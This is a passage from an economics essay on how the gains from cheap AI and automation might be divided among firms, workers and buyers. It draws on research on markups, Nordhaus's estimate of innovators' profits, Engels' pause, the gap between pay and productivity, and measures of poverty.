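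Goldstein and Salib do not claim that the future they describe would necessarily benefit ordinary people. Their argument covers companies that develop models, and they acknowledge that a chip manufacturer or another supplier could take the gains instead. They would leave AI developers' prices alone for now, because some temporary profit encourages invention. Korinek and Vipra would examine mergers between AI companies and their suppliers more closely. These positions are compatible, since a government could leave the price of models alone and still stop one company from controlling the chips.

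### When the firms that use AI keep the savings

Cheap AI reaches most households through other firms, such as shops, banks and manufacturers, which may have market power of their own. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model firms that must pay a fixed cost before using AI. Large firms adopt it first because they can spread that cost over more sales.

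As AI spreads, these large firms gain customers at first. Later, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. The turning point comes when about 15 percent of firms use AI, and about 18 percent of American firms already do. Further adoption should therefore make industries less concentrated.

If more firms adopt AI because it becomes cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, even as the largest firms lose market share. Firms that use AI pass on only part of their savings because their customers are not very sensitive to price. If a shop's cost per item falls from $10 to $6 and its price falls from $15 to $12, buyers save $3, but the markup rises from 1.5 to 2 times cost.

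Firooz and colleagues also compared American industries, using job advertisements that asked for AI skills as a sign of AI adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, industries that adopted more AI became more concentrated. Between 2019 and 2025 that link disappeared, but markups still rose faster in industries that adopted more. AI may not have caused the rise, since growing and profitable firms may be quicker to hire AI specialists. But the findings suggest that fierce competition among AI companies won't guarantee low prices in shops.

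### What a socially minded AI company would charge

Several AI companies say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what price such a company should set if it were a monopolist. They change the ordinary monopoly formula by adding one number, *M*, so that the price becomes

*P* = *cε* / (*ε* − *M*)

As before, *c* is marginal cost and *ε* is the elasticity of demand. A company that cares only about profit sets *M* at 1 and charges the usual monopoly price, which is $2 if *c* is $1 and *ε* is 2. One that cares only about the total benefit to everyone sets *M* at 0 and charges marginal cost, which is $1 in this example. A company that wants to protect workers from sudden falls in pay may set *M* above 1 and charge more than the monopoly price.

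Lehr and Restrepo apply this to 525 American occupations. For each, they imagine an AI system that can do the work at half the cost of people. The table shows the price of work that costs $20 when people do it and $10 when AI does. The socially minded companies in the table would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for others.

| What the company cares about | Price at first | Price in the very long run |
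|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit and total benefit | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| Profit, benefit, fairness and stable wages, for AI that replaces low-paid work | $13.30 | $12.00 |
| The same, for AI that replaces high-paid work | $11.50 | $12.00 |

The profit-seeking company raises its price over time because the workers it competes with gradually leave for other jobs. In low-paid occupations, the company with several aims starts with a high price to give workers time to move, then lowers it.

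A low price for AI hurts those workers because their pay has to match that price, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. Their pay falls by 34 percent when the profit-seeking company arrives, and by about 42 percent when the company that cares about total benefit arrives. Lehr and Restrepo still favour a price near marginal cost, except perhaps in the first few years, because they calculate that buyers gain much more than the workers lose.

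Concern for the poor hardly changes the result. One reason is that low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, because many cashiers have a partner or parent who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. Even when Lehr and Restrepo multiplied the weight the company gave to inequality by ten, it raised its prices for AI that replaced low-paid work by only about one percentage point of cost.

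An average can obscure the losses of a cashier who supports a family alone, and cheaper goods may do little to make up for them. The calculation also covers only one occupation at a time. If AI replaced cashiers, drivers and cleaners together, those workers would have fewer jobs to move to, and the 4 percent a year who Lehr and Restrepo assume will move to other work might not find any.

A company that chose a low price would help buyers without any tax or transfer, as Gilead did when it licensed lenacapavir for free. But Gilead gave up little revenue, whereas an AI company that followed Lehr and Restrepo's advice would also charge its best customers less. Its shareholders might object, particularly if they had bought their shares expecting large profits.

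## How past productivity gains were divided between firms, workers and buyers

Medicines, solar panels and AI models make up only a small part of any economy. The broadest estimate of who gains from innovation comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004), which covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the benefit. If the makers of replicators kept as little, most of the benefit would probably reach buyers through lower prices, as the optimists expect.

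### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

Suppose competing companies all make a good at a cost of *C*₀, so its price is also *C*₀. An inventor then finds a way to make it for *C*₁. In Nordhaus's model, the new price is

*P*₁ = *C*₁ + *α*(*C*₀ − *C*₁)

where *α* is the fraction of the saving that the inventor keeps. If the cost falls from $10 to $9 and *α* is 0.07, the price falls to $9.07, and buyers get 93 cents of the dollar saved. The inventor's advantage then fades as patents expire and rivals copy the idea or find a better one. Nordhaus assumed that it fades by about 20 percent a year, a rate consistent with data on how long owners keep renewing their patents.

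Nobody can observe *α* directly, so Nordhaus looked for its effect on profits. If innovators keep much of the value they create, profit margins should be higher when productivity grows quickly. In one version of the calculation, margins were about 0.39 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of productivity growth. When an advantage fades by 20 percent a year, its lifetime value is about five times its value in the first year. Dividing 0.39 by five gives an *α* of about 0.078. Eight versions gave values between about 0.06 and 0.10, and Nordhaus settled on 0.07.

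The inventor's 7 percent share shrinks every year, while everyone else keeps benefiting. Nordhaus added up both over time, discounting future profits by 10 percent a year, and estimated that the inventor keeps 2.2 percent of the total benefit. Other assumptions gave results from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. A follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), extended the work to major industries and reached the same conclusion.

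The table applies the price rule to a replicator that cuts the cost of a good from $100 to $1.

| Fraction of the saving the inventor keeps at first | Price at first | Price after 5 years | Price after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $7.93 | $3.55 | $1.94 |
| 50% | $50.50 | $19.21 | $7.70 |
| 100% | $100.00 | $37.42 | $14.40 |

These prices only illustrate the rule, because Nordhaus built the model for small innovations. An inventor who cuts costs by 1 percent has little to gain from a big price cut, but one who cuts them by 99 percent may earn more by selling to many new customers. The coat monopolist who faced straight-line demand would charge $50.50 even if the old method cost $90, whereas the rule with *α* at 1 gives a price of $90. The estimate of *α* also comes from years when productivity typically grew by a percent or two, so it can't show how much of the gain from a single enormous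 improvement one company would keep.

The 2.2 percent also excludes a normal return on research. If a company spends $1 million on a chair design and recovers only that sum plus a fair reward for the risk, Nordhaus counts no innovator's profit, even though every buyer pays more than marginal cost. Innovators' profits can therefore be low by this measure while markups are high on goods that are expensive to design and cheap to make.

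The average also covers very different industries. Nordhaus remarked that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new products while their patents last, "and sometimes after". This is consistent with the high prices of HIV drugs before generics arrived. In farming, productivity grew very quickly without making farmers or farm equipment makers especially profitable.

Nordhaus used the result to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. If internet and computer companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created, their shares should have gained about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7 percent, the gain should have been about $410 billion. Nordhaus thought imitators would quickly compete away most of the profit. The crash supported this view, but Google, Apple and Microsoft have earned enormous profits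 for many years since, so the estimate may be less reliable for the period after 2001.

### Whether markups have risen

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the average markup of publicly listed American companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. If costs had stayed the same, that increase would have raised prices by a third.

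Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred markups from how much companies spend on inputs they can easily adjust, such as materials and most labour. Suppose using 1 percent more of these inputs raises output by 0.85 percent. A company with no market power would then spend 85 cents of each dollar of sales on them. A company that spends only 70 cents has a markup of 0.85 divided by 0.70, or 1.21, and one that spends 53 cents has a markup of 1.60.

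The typical company's markup did not change. The average rose because a minority of companies charged much higher markups and because sales shifted towards companies whose markups were already high. Some of the extra markup paid for overhead, such as marketing and management, which grew from 15 to 21 percent of total costs. But the average profit rate also rose, from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent.

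Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, tried to reproduce these results and found that the original code had dropped 27 percent of the observations, which the article did not disclose. Most of the dropped observations came from companies that do not report overhead separately. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS, for example, have not always done so. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups than the rest, and the difference grew over time.

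With the missing companies restored and finance left out, the average markup rose only from slightly under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Benkard and colleagues treated finance separately because the data count the interest a lender receives as sales but usually don't count the interest it pays as a cost. Measured this way, the markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rose from 2.67 in 2011 to 21.3 in 2016.

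De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that a few small drug companies with almost no sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed every drug manufacturer and got nearly the same result. This makes their case for a modest rise in markups stronger than the opposing one, at least for this method and these data. But they confirmed that sales had moved towards companies with high markups. Markups within the average company had fallen.

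Baker and Scott Morton still think that market power has grown in the United States for decades, because several studies using very different methods point the same way. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that rejects this view, cites a review by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu. They noted that industries look less concentrated when researchers define markets narrowly, around products that buyers regard as substitutes. ITIF adds that counting imports lowers concentration further. Yurukoglu also worked on the critique of De Loecker and colleagues, so the review and that critique are not fully independent.

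Even the larger estimate of the rise in markups would matter less for a replicator than for ordinary improvements in production. A rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would cancel a 25 percent fall in cost, leaving the price about the same. If the cost fell by 99 percent, the price would still fall by 98.7 percent with the same rise in markup. Market power would keep a replicated coat expensive only if its seller could charge many times its cost, as a drug company with a patent sometimes can.

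### What happened to prices in six industries

Studies of single industries can be more informative about buyers because they track prices as well as markups. Miller's *Rising Market Power* compares six such studies.

| Industry | Period | Markups | Prices after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged consumer goods | 2005–2019 | Rose | Roughly flat |
| Cement | 1974–2019 | Rose modestly | About the same at the end |
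| Wholesaling | 1992–2012 | Rose | Fell |
| Steel | 1963–2002 | Fell | Fell |
| Cars | 1980–2018 | Fell | Rose, but quality improved |
| Airlines | 1990–2019 | Rose | Fell, before extra fees |

Cement and steel show that buyers' gains from new technology depend heavily on the kind of technology. New cement kilns used less fuel but were expensive to build, so large plants gained an advantage and many others closed. Production costs fell, but weaker competition roughly cancelled out the benefit to buyers. In steel, small plants called minimills could compete with much bigger ones, and markups fell. A household replicator looks more like a minimill than a cement kiln, unless the cost of designing its products favours very large sellers.

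Packaged goods are the least encouraging case, because they include many things that poor households buy every week. Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, studied more than 100 product categories and found that markups rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019. Prices rose slightly faster than inflation while marginal costs fell, so on average buyers got none of the saving. If a price stays the same and its markup rises by 30 percent, the cost must have fallen by 23 percent.

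One likely reason margins rose is that shoppers became less sensitive to price, though nobody has established why. It is also unclear how much of the extra margin became profit and how much paid for investment in areas such as logistics. Miller, who worked on both this study and the critique of De Loecker and colleagues, concludes that quality-adjusted prices did not rise in any of the six industries. So buyers did not lose from these changes, but in some industries they gained much less than they would have if prices had fallen in line with costs.

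### Superstar firms and the labour share

If companies spend less of each dollar of sales on inputs, less of it may go to workers. The labour share, the portion of income paid to workers, has fallen in many industrialised countries. In American businesses outside farming, it averaged around 64 percent in the second half of the twentieth century and fell to about 54 percent by the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of the decline comes from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between work and capital.

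The economists David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen attribute much of the fall in workers' share of income to the growth of "superstar" firms, very productive companies that have gained market share. Suppose one retailer pays its workers 70 percent of its income, while a more automated rival pays 40 percent. If each generates half of the industry's income, workers get 55 percent of the total. If the automated retailer's share of that income grows to 80 percent, workers get 46 percent, even though neither company has changed how it divides its income.

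De Loecker and colleagues also found that large companies with high markups account for most of the fall in the labour share, but they attribute both the companies' size and their low spending on workers to market power. If a superstar firm grew by charging less, poor households that bought from it gained something even as workers' share fell, but they could lose as both buyers and workers if it grew by shutting out rivals.

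As Nordhaus points out, pay can rise while the labour share falls if output grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently lower the labour share but raise average wages. The paper assumes competitive markets and notes that wages in some sectors could fall and inequality could rise.

### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known example of pay falling behind productivity. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reported that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers near its end.

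These figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method should have given a 39 percent rise in output per worker, and that Allen's own price index implied an 18 percent rise in wages. Other historians have calculated much larger wage gains.

| Estimate | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
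|---|---|
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 47% |

Clark's figures show hardly any gap to explain. Allen replied that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that wage growth pauses even in Clark's series. Crafts disagrees with Allen about much else but also sees no good reason to prefer the more optimistic wage data.

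Allen and Crafts disagree mainly about the labour share, which is workers' share of income. Allen calculated that it fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, while Crafts found that it rose slightly, to 60 percent. The difference comes mostly from the prices used to adjust wages. Dividing wages by the price of what workers buy measures their standard of living, but calculating their share of income requires dividing wages by the price of what they produce. Allen did not have the data to do this year by year. Between 1770 and 1840, British earnings rose by 27 percent measured against what workers bought and by 40 percent measured against what they made, while output per worker rose by 44 percent.

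Part of the gain from higher productivity in British factories went to foreign buyers. The factories exported cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper, and between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of its imports. British workers spent most of their money on food and rent, and only a small part on the goods where productivity had risen most. This limited how much the productivity gains lowered their cost of living, even though their employers were not keeping a much larger share of income.

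Crafts found that profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 9 percent. This may not contradict Henry George, who expected land to absorb the gains, because "land" in these figures means farmland. Allen's data count income from housing as profit, so a rise in the rent of city homes would show up as a gain for capital.

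### Why British wages lagged

Allen's explanation begins with a shortage of capital. New methods increased the demand for factories and machines, and for homes and streets in the growing cities. Labor could not easily replace this equipment, so each new industrial job required more investment. Workers saved almost nothing, so landlords and business owners paid for it. Because demand for capital grew faster than their savings, the return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth.

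The owners invested part of these profits, and the investment rate rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. Eventually there was enough equipment for the larger and more productive workforce, and wages began to rise with output. Population growth delayed the rise in wages. When Allen ran the model without population growth, wages barely lagged behind productivity.

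Self-copying machines could end a shortage of capital in weeks rather than decades. But extra capital raised British wages because firms still needed workers to operate it, and firms would no longer need them under the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe.

Other explanations emphasize events and politics. War and bad harvests made food expensive early in the century, and the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846 by restricting grain imports. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) stress workers' lack of bargaining power and argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks or leads to enough hiring elsewhere. Crafts thinks the productivity gains themselves were small. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830. The population was also growing rapidly, which would have lowered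 wages in earlier centuries.

National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) describes how handloom weavers first gained from automation, because machine-spun yarn made their main material cheaper. According to Crafts, their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over the weaving, and by 1830 weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The economist David Ricardo, who had believed that machines were bound to help workers, changed his mind after seeing the weavers' wages collapse.

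The economy also created other jobs. The lower middle class, which included many clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 9 percent of families in 1798 to 15 percent in 1846. These jobs helped the next generation more than they helped weavers who were already fifty.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, the journalist Sarah O'Connor doubts that wage data from the industrial revolution can settle arguments about AI. She points out that the data are patchy and that most workers had no vote or modern welfare state. The data also leave out working hours, child labour and the loss of independence, which people at the time fought over bitterly.

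### American pay and productivity since 1973

The gap between American pay and productivity has led people to ask whether Engels' pause has returned, as in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). A widely quoted version of the figures comes from Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to trade unions. They calculated in 2015 that productivity had risen by 72 percent between 1973 and 2014, while a typical worker's hourly pay and benefits had risen by only 9 percent.

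This comparison combines three gaps. Highly paid employees gained more than typical ones, so average pay rose faster than typical pay. Workers as a whole received a smaller share of income, particularly after 2000. Prices rose faster for what Americans bought than for what they produced, which includes equipment such as computers. Bivens and Mishel attributed more than two-thirds of the total gap to inequality, including the fall in the labour share, and the rest to prices.

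A simple example shows how much the price index can matter. Suppose productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, the price of what workers produce rises by 3 percent, and the price of what they buy rises by 3.5 percent. If employers raise money wages just enough to keep labour's share of income constant, then after 40 years productivity will have grown by 68 percent but the buying power of wages by only 38 percent.

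The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that average pay, including benefits, should be compared with productivity using output prices for both. On that basis, pay had almost kept up with productivity since 1970. This is the right way to find out whether employers kept a larger share of what workers produced. For poverty, the prices of what households buy matter more, because output prices also cover goods they don't buy, such as industrial robots.

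The choice of consumer price index also affects the result. The Federal Reserve's preferred index has generally risen a few tenths of a percentage point a year more slowly than the Consumer Price Index, partly because it accounts more fully for people switching to cheaper goods. A difference of 0.3 points a year adds about 13 percent to measured real pay over 40 years. That would reduce the gap Bivens and Mishel found, but most of it would remain.

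*Productivity and Pay* (Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, 2017) examined whether pay grew faster in periods when productivity did, to try to separate the effect of productivity from other influences on pay. Between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 points more growth in average and median pay. For production workers and others who don't supervise anyone, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

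These results suggest that higher productivity still raised typical pay while other forces, such as weaker unions or competition from imports, held it down. Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap between productivity and typical pay. If it did, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity grew fastest, but they found little sign of this. The technology of those decades still needed plenty of workers, so their findings may not apply to machines that replace nearly all of them.

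### Farming

Farming comes closer than most industries to what the optimists expect, because buyers received so much of the gain. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021, while the total quantity of land, labour, machinery and materials that farmers used hardly increased. After inflation, the prices farmers received for maize and wheat fell by roughly 80 percent between 1950 and 2000.

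Farmers could not keep the gain because thousands of them sold the same crops. The economist Willard Cochrane called their situation a treadmill. The first farmers to adopt a better seed or tractor made more money, but as others followed, output rose and prices fell. Farmers who had not yet adopted it then had to do so to stay in business.

Suppose 100 farms each grow 100 bushels of wheat and sell them at $5 a bushel. A new seed then doubles the yield. People don't want twice as much bread, so even at $3 a bushel they buy only 20 percent more wheat, and 60 farms can grow it all. Each remaining farm earns $600 instead of $500. Buyers get more wheat for $36,000 than they used to get for $50,000, and the families on the other 40 farms have to find another way to make a living.

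Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. The number of farms fell from a peak of 6.8 million in 1935 to about 1.9 million in 2022. Many people who left farming found better-paid work in growing cities, but the move was often forced and painful, especially for Black tenant farmers in the South who lost their livelihoods when landowners mechanised cotton farming. Very cheap automated production could drive producers out of manufacturing in the same way, and the people who left would need another industry that still had jobs for them.

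The prices shoppers paid fell less than the prices farmers received. The share of disposable income that American households spent on food fell from about 17 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent in 2000, partly because food became relatively cheaper and partly because incomes rose. Farmers now receive about 16 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food, and most of the rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants. If crops became free and nothing else changed, food would be only about a sixth cheaper.

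Governments also influenced how the gains were divided. Since the 1930s, the United States has paid farmers subsidies and at times limited production to support prices, so farming doesn't show how competition alone would have divided the gains. Some of this money raised the value of farmland, which benefited its owners. Nordhaus excluded farming from the calculation of innovators' profits because so much of the capital in farming is land.

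## Whether cheaper goods reduced poverty

Poor households may benefit less than others when prices fall, because they buy different things. Official inflation figures don't show this difference. The US consumer price index weights each product by total spending on it, so a household that spends $150,000 a year counts five times as much as one that spends $30,000.

### Inflation for rich and poor households

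In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) calculated a separate inflation rate for each fifth of American households by income. The main data came from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcodes on their purchases between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest. Over 11 years, that made the poorest fifth's shopping about 7 percent more expensive relative to the richest fifth's.

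The gap grows to 0.88 points a year when Jaravel counts the value of new products, which benefited richer households more. It shrinks to 0.37 points for everything households buy, including housing and services. But that estimate uses only 256 spending categories, so it misses differences between the brands that rich and poor people choose within a category.

Jaravel's explanation is that spending on premium goods grew quickly as high-income households received more of the country's income. Companies responded by introducing new products, and the competition lowered the prices of existing premium goods. Organic spinach cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7 percent more in 2015.

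Causation could also run the other way, since falling prices attract buyers. To rule this out, Jaravel used changes in population. If the number of retired people grows quickly, for example, demand rises for the products they tend to buy, whether or not prices have changed. When population changes made demand for a group of products grow 1 percentage point faster, inflation for the existing products in that group was 0.42 percentage points lower. Smaller markups explained at least half of that effect. Jaravel estimates that the whole process accounts for about half of the inflation gap between the richest and poorest fifths.

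Companies would have the same reason to design for richer customers if replicators did the manufacturing, because design would be most of the cost. But the gap Jaravel found is small compared with the fall in prices that a replicator might cause. If goods bought by the rich fell from $100 to $10 over twenty years, and prices for the poor rose 0.66% a year relative to prices for the rich, goods bought by the poor would fall from $100 to about $11.40.

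Later studies also found higher inflation for poorer households. *Beyond the Myths* (Kearney and Sullivan, 2025) cites an estimate by Jaravel that prices for the poorest fifth rose about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the overall index over four decades, which compounds to a gap of about 17 percent.

During the inflation that followed the pandemic, prices rose fastest for the cheapest brands. Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2024) call this "cheapflation" in *Price discounts and cheapflation during the post-pandemic inflation surge*, a study of food prices at 91 large retailers in ten countries. In the United States, prices rose 30 percent for the cheapest foods and 22 percent for the most expensive between January 2020 and May 2024, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2024). Richer shoppers could save money by switching to cheaper brands, but households that already bought the cheapest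 could not.

Cheapflation may partly reflect the cost of ingredients. If flour for a loaf of bread costs 20 cents more and bakers raise their prices by the same amount, a $1 loaf becomes 20 percent more expensive and a $4 loaf only 5 percent. The economist Kunal Sangani has found that American retailers often pass on ingredient costs cent for cent. Falling costs favour poor households for the same reason, since a saving of 40 cents takes 40 percent off the $1 loaf and 10 percent off the $4 loaf. A machine that made ingredients nearly free might therefore help buyers of basic brands most.

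### Goods compared with housing and care

Price changes differ much more between kinds of spending than between brands. The table gives approximate changes in American prices, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The last column compares them with the rise in average hourly pay for workers who don't supervise anyone, which was about 115 percent.

| | Change in price, 2000–2024 | What an hour's pay bought in 2024, compared with 2000 |
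|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Almost none | About twice as much |
| Everything households buy | +80% | Almost a fifth more |
| Medical care | +115% | About the same |
| Rent | +130% | Slightly less |

Child care also more than doubled in price. Baumol's cost disease partly explains why care rose in price more than goods did, and limits on building partly explain the rise in rents. Clothing probably stayed cheap more because companies moved production to countries with lower wages than because they automated it, so clothing prices don't isolate the effect of automation.

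Television prices fell by more than 95 percent on the official measure, but this exaggerates what a poor household saved, because statisticians count a larger, sharper screen as a price cut. Someone who would be happy with the old kind of television still has to buy what shops now sell, and the cheapest new set costs far more than 5 percent of what the cheapest one cost in 2000.

The poorest fifth of American households spend about 3 percent of their budget on clothing and about 42 percent on housing. If clothing prices fell by half, these households would save 1.5 percent of their budget, but a rise of less than 4 percent in housing costs would cancel the saving. Cheaper manufactured goods have made poor Americans better off, but have done little to reduce their largest expense, housing.

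### American poverty before and after transfers

*Poverty and Dependency in the United States, 1939–2023* (Burkhauser and Corinth, 2026) uses census and survey data to compare what people received from work and property with what they had after taxes and benefits, in order to find out how much poverty fell without redistribution. Its poverty line has the same buying power in every year, equal to $22,937 a year for a household of four in 2023 prices. The line was set so that 19.5 percent of Americans were poor in 1963, the official rate just before President Lyndon Johnson declared a "War on Poverty".

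| Year | Poor before taxes and transfers | Poor after taxes and transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 48.6% | 48.5% |
| 1959 | 22.5% | 21.2% |
| 1967 | 17.9% | 13.7% |
| 2023 | 14.0% | 3.7% |

Between 1939 and 1959, poverty fell by more than half with very little help from transfers. This is the best American evidence that a growing economy can greatly reduce absolute poverty on its own. Some of the decline, however, came from recovery from the Great Depression, because the economy had not fully recovered by 1939.

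After 1967, poverty measured after taxes and transfers fell by another 10 percentage points, but poverty measured before them fell by only 3.9 points. The typical American's real income more than doubled between 1963 and 2023, yet in 2023 about one person in seven still lived in a household whose income from work, property and other private sources was below a poverty line set sixty years earlier.

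Many of these people are retired. Burkhauser and Corinth count Social Security, the state pension, as a transfer. 45 percent of older Americans get more than half their income from the government. As the population ages, more people have little income from work, even if no working-age person becomes poorer. But poverty before transfers also fell slowly among children and working-age adults.

The gap between the two columns does not measure how many people would be poor if the government abolished the transfers. Without Social Security, people would probably save more and retire later. Some benefits may discourage paid work, though tax credits for low earners can encourage it. Burkhauser and Corinth warn against treating the gap as the effect of government policy. They also warn against assuming that poverty would have kept falling after 1963 without the new programmes, since economic growth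 had slowed.

The pandemic shows more clearly how transfers can affect poverty in the short run. Burkhauser and Corinth used a poverty line high enough to count about a fifth of Americans as poor in 2023. By that measure, the poverty rate fell from 20.7 percent in 2019 to 13.2 percent in 2021, when the government sent households large payments. It returned to 20.4 percent in 2022, after most of the payments had stopped. Both changes were too fast to be explained by new technology.

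Poverty is still far more common in families where nobody works. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) puts the official poverty rate at 10.2 percent, the lowest on record. The rate was 30.8 percent among people in families where nobody worked, 5.6 percent where one person worked full-time all year and nobody else worked, and 0.3 percent where at least two people worked full-time all year. The official measure doesn't count food aid or tax credits, and illness or old age can cause both poverty and a lack of work. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that cheap goods have made a wage unnecessary.

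Relative poverty changed little over the long run. Burkhauser and Corinth also measured poverty using a line that stayed at 56 percent of the typical income. By that measure, 25.4 percent of Americans were poor in 1939, 19.5 percent in 1963 and 20.8 percent in 2023.

### How the price index changes the result

The official American poverty rate fell much less than these figures suggest, from 19.5 percent in 1963 to 11.1 percent in 2023. Burkhauser and Corinth closely reproduced the official rate and then changed one part of the method at a time.

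| Method, with each change added to those above it | Fall in poverty, 1963–2023 |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the official method | 8.2 points |
| Use a price index that rises more slowly | 11.6 points |
| Assume everyone in a household shares income | 13.2 points |
| Subtract taxes and add tax credits | 14.5 points |
| Add food aid, housing aid and school meals | 15.7 points |
| Add the value of health insurance | 17.8 points |

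The choice of price index makes the largest difference of any single step. Statisticians raise the poverty line each year in line with prices so that its buying power stays the same. The official line follows the Consumer Price Index, while Burkhauser and Corinth used the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which the Federal Reserve prefers. According to Kearney and Sullivan, the PCE index has risen about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly since 1980. By 2023, that difference had made the official line about 14 percent higher than it would have been under the PCE index, so more people fell below it.

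Between 1939 and 1963, however, the PCE index rose faster than the Consumer Price Index, so using it made the measured fall in poverty 2.2 points smaller.

Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan measure poverty by what households consume rather than by their income, because surveys miss a good deal of income, particularly benefits, and a family can live on savings for a while after its income falls. In *Winning the War* (2012), they found that consumption poverty fell by 26.4 percentage points between 1960 and 2010, after correcting for indexes that overstate inflation. They attribute a substantial part of the decline to tax changes and consider Social Security important too, but find that other transfer programmes played only a small role. Tax cuts and credits for poor households are redistribution, so this result does not show that growth alone reduced poverty.

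Kearney and Sullivan extend the comparison to 2023. They set each measure at 13 percent in 1980.

| Measure | Poverty in 1980 | Poverty in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Income after taxes and most benefits | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Consumption | 13.0% | 2.4% |

Jaravel's findings complicate these results because poor households face higher inflation than the average index shows. Kearney and Sullivan reply that the Consumer Price Index (CPI) overstates inflation by about 0.8 percentage points a year. If prices for the poorest fifth rise 0.4 points a year faster than the CPI, their true inflation rate is still 0.4 points below it. The PCE index is only 0.3 points below the CPI, so a poverty line based on poor households' own prices would show a slightly larger decline in poverty than one based on the PCE index.

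This reply depends on the 0.8-point correction applying equally to everyone. Part of the overstatement comes from new and better products, which the index undervalues. Jaravel found that richer households gained more from new products, so the correction for poor households may need to be smaller. If the correction for poor households were only 0.4 points, their true inflation rate would equal the Consumer Price Index rate, and more people would count as poor in 2023 than under the PCE index. Historians' conclusions about British wages during the industrial revolution also depend on whose prices they use.

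None of this makes it likely that absolute poverty stayed the same. In 1940 nearly half of American homes lacked complete plumbing, and by 1990 only about 1 percent did. But a rate of 3.7 or 2.4 percent means that few Americans live below an old and very low standard. Kearney and Sullivan point out that the 1963 standard is about 25 percent below today's official line for a family of four. People who, like Yudkowsky, are puzzled that poverty has survived so much growth usually have a higher standard in mind.

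### Extreme poverty around the world

The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day. It measures this in 2021 prices and adjusts for the cost of living, so that $3.00 buys about as much in Ethiopia as in the United States. In 2024, 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, were extremely poor. The Bank projects that this share will fall to 9.8 percent in 2026.

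These figures, too, depend on how statisticians compare prices. In June 2025 the Bank replaced its $2.15 line, in 2017 prices, with the $3.00 line. Our World in Data explains that the Bank changed its estimates of people's incomes at the same time. The revision added about 125 million to the count of poor people, although new surveys showed that many of the poor consumed more than the Bank had thought.

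Such revisions are too small to explain the long-run decline. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, even though the world's population grew by roughly 3 billion. The Bank attributes most of the decline to rapid, widely shared growth in East and South Asia. Governments there also ran schools, built roads and paid benefits, but most of the people who escaped extreme poverty did not escape it through transfers.

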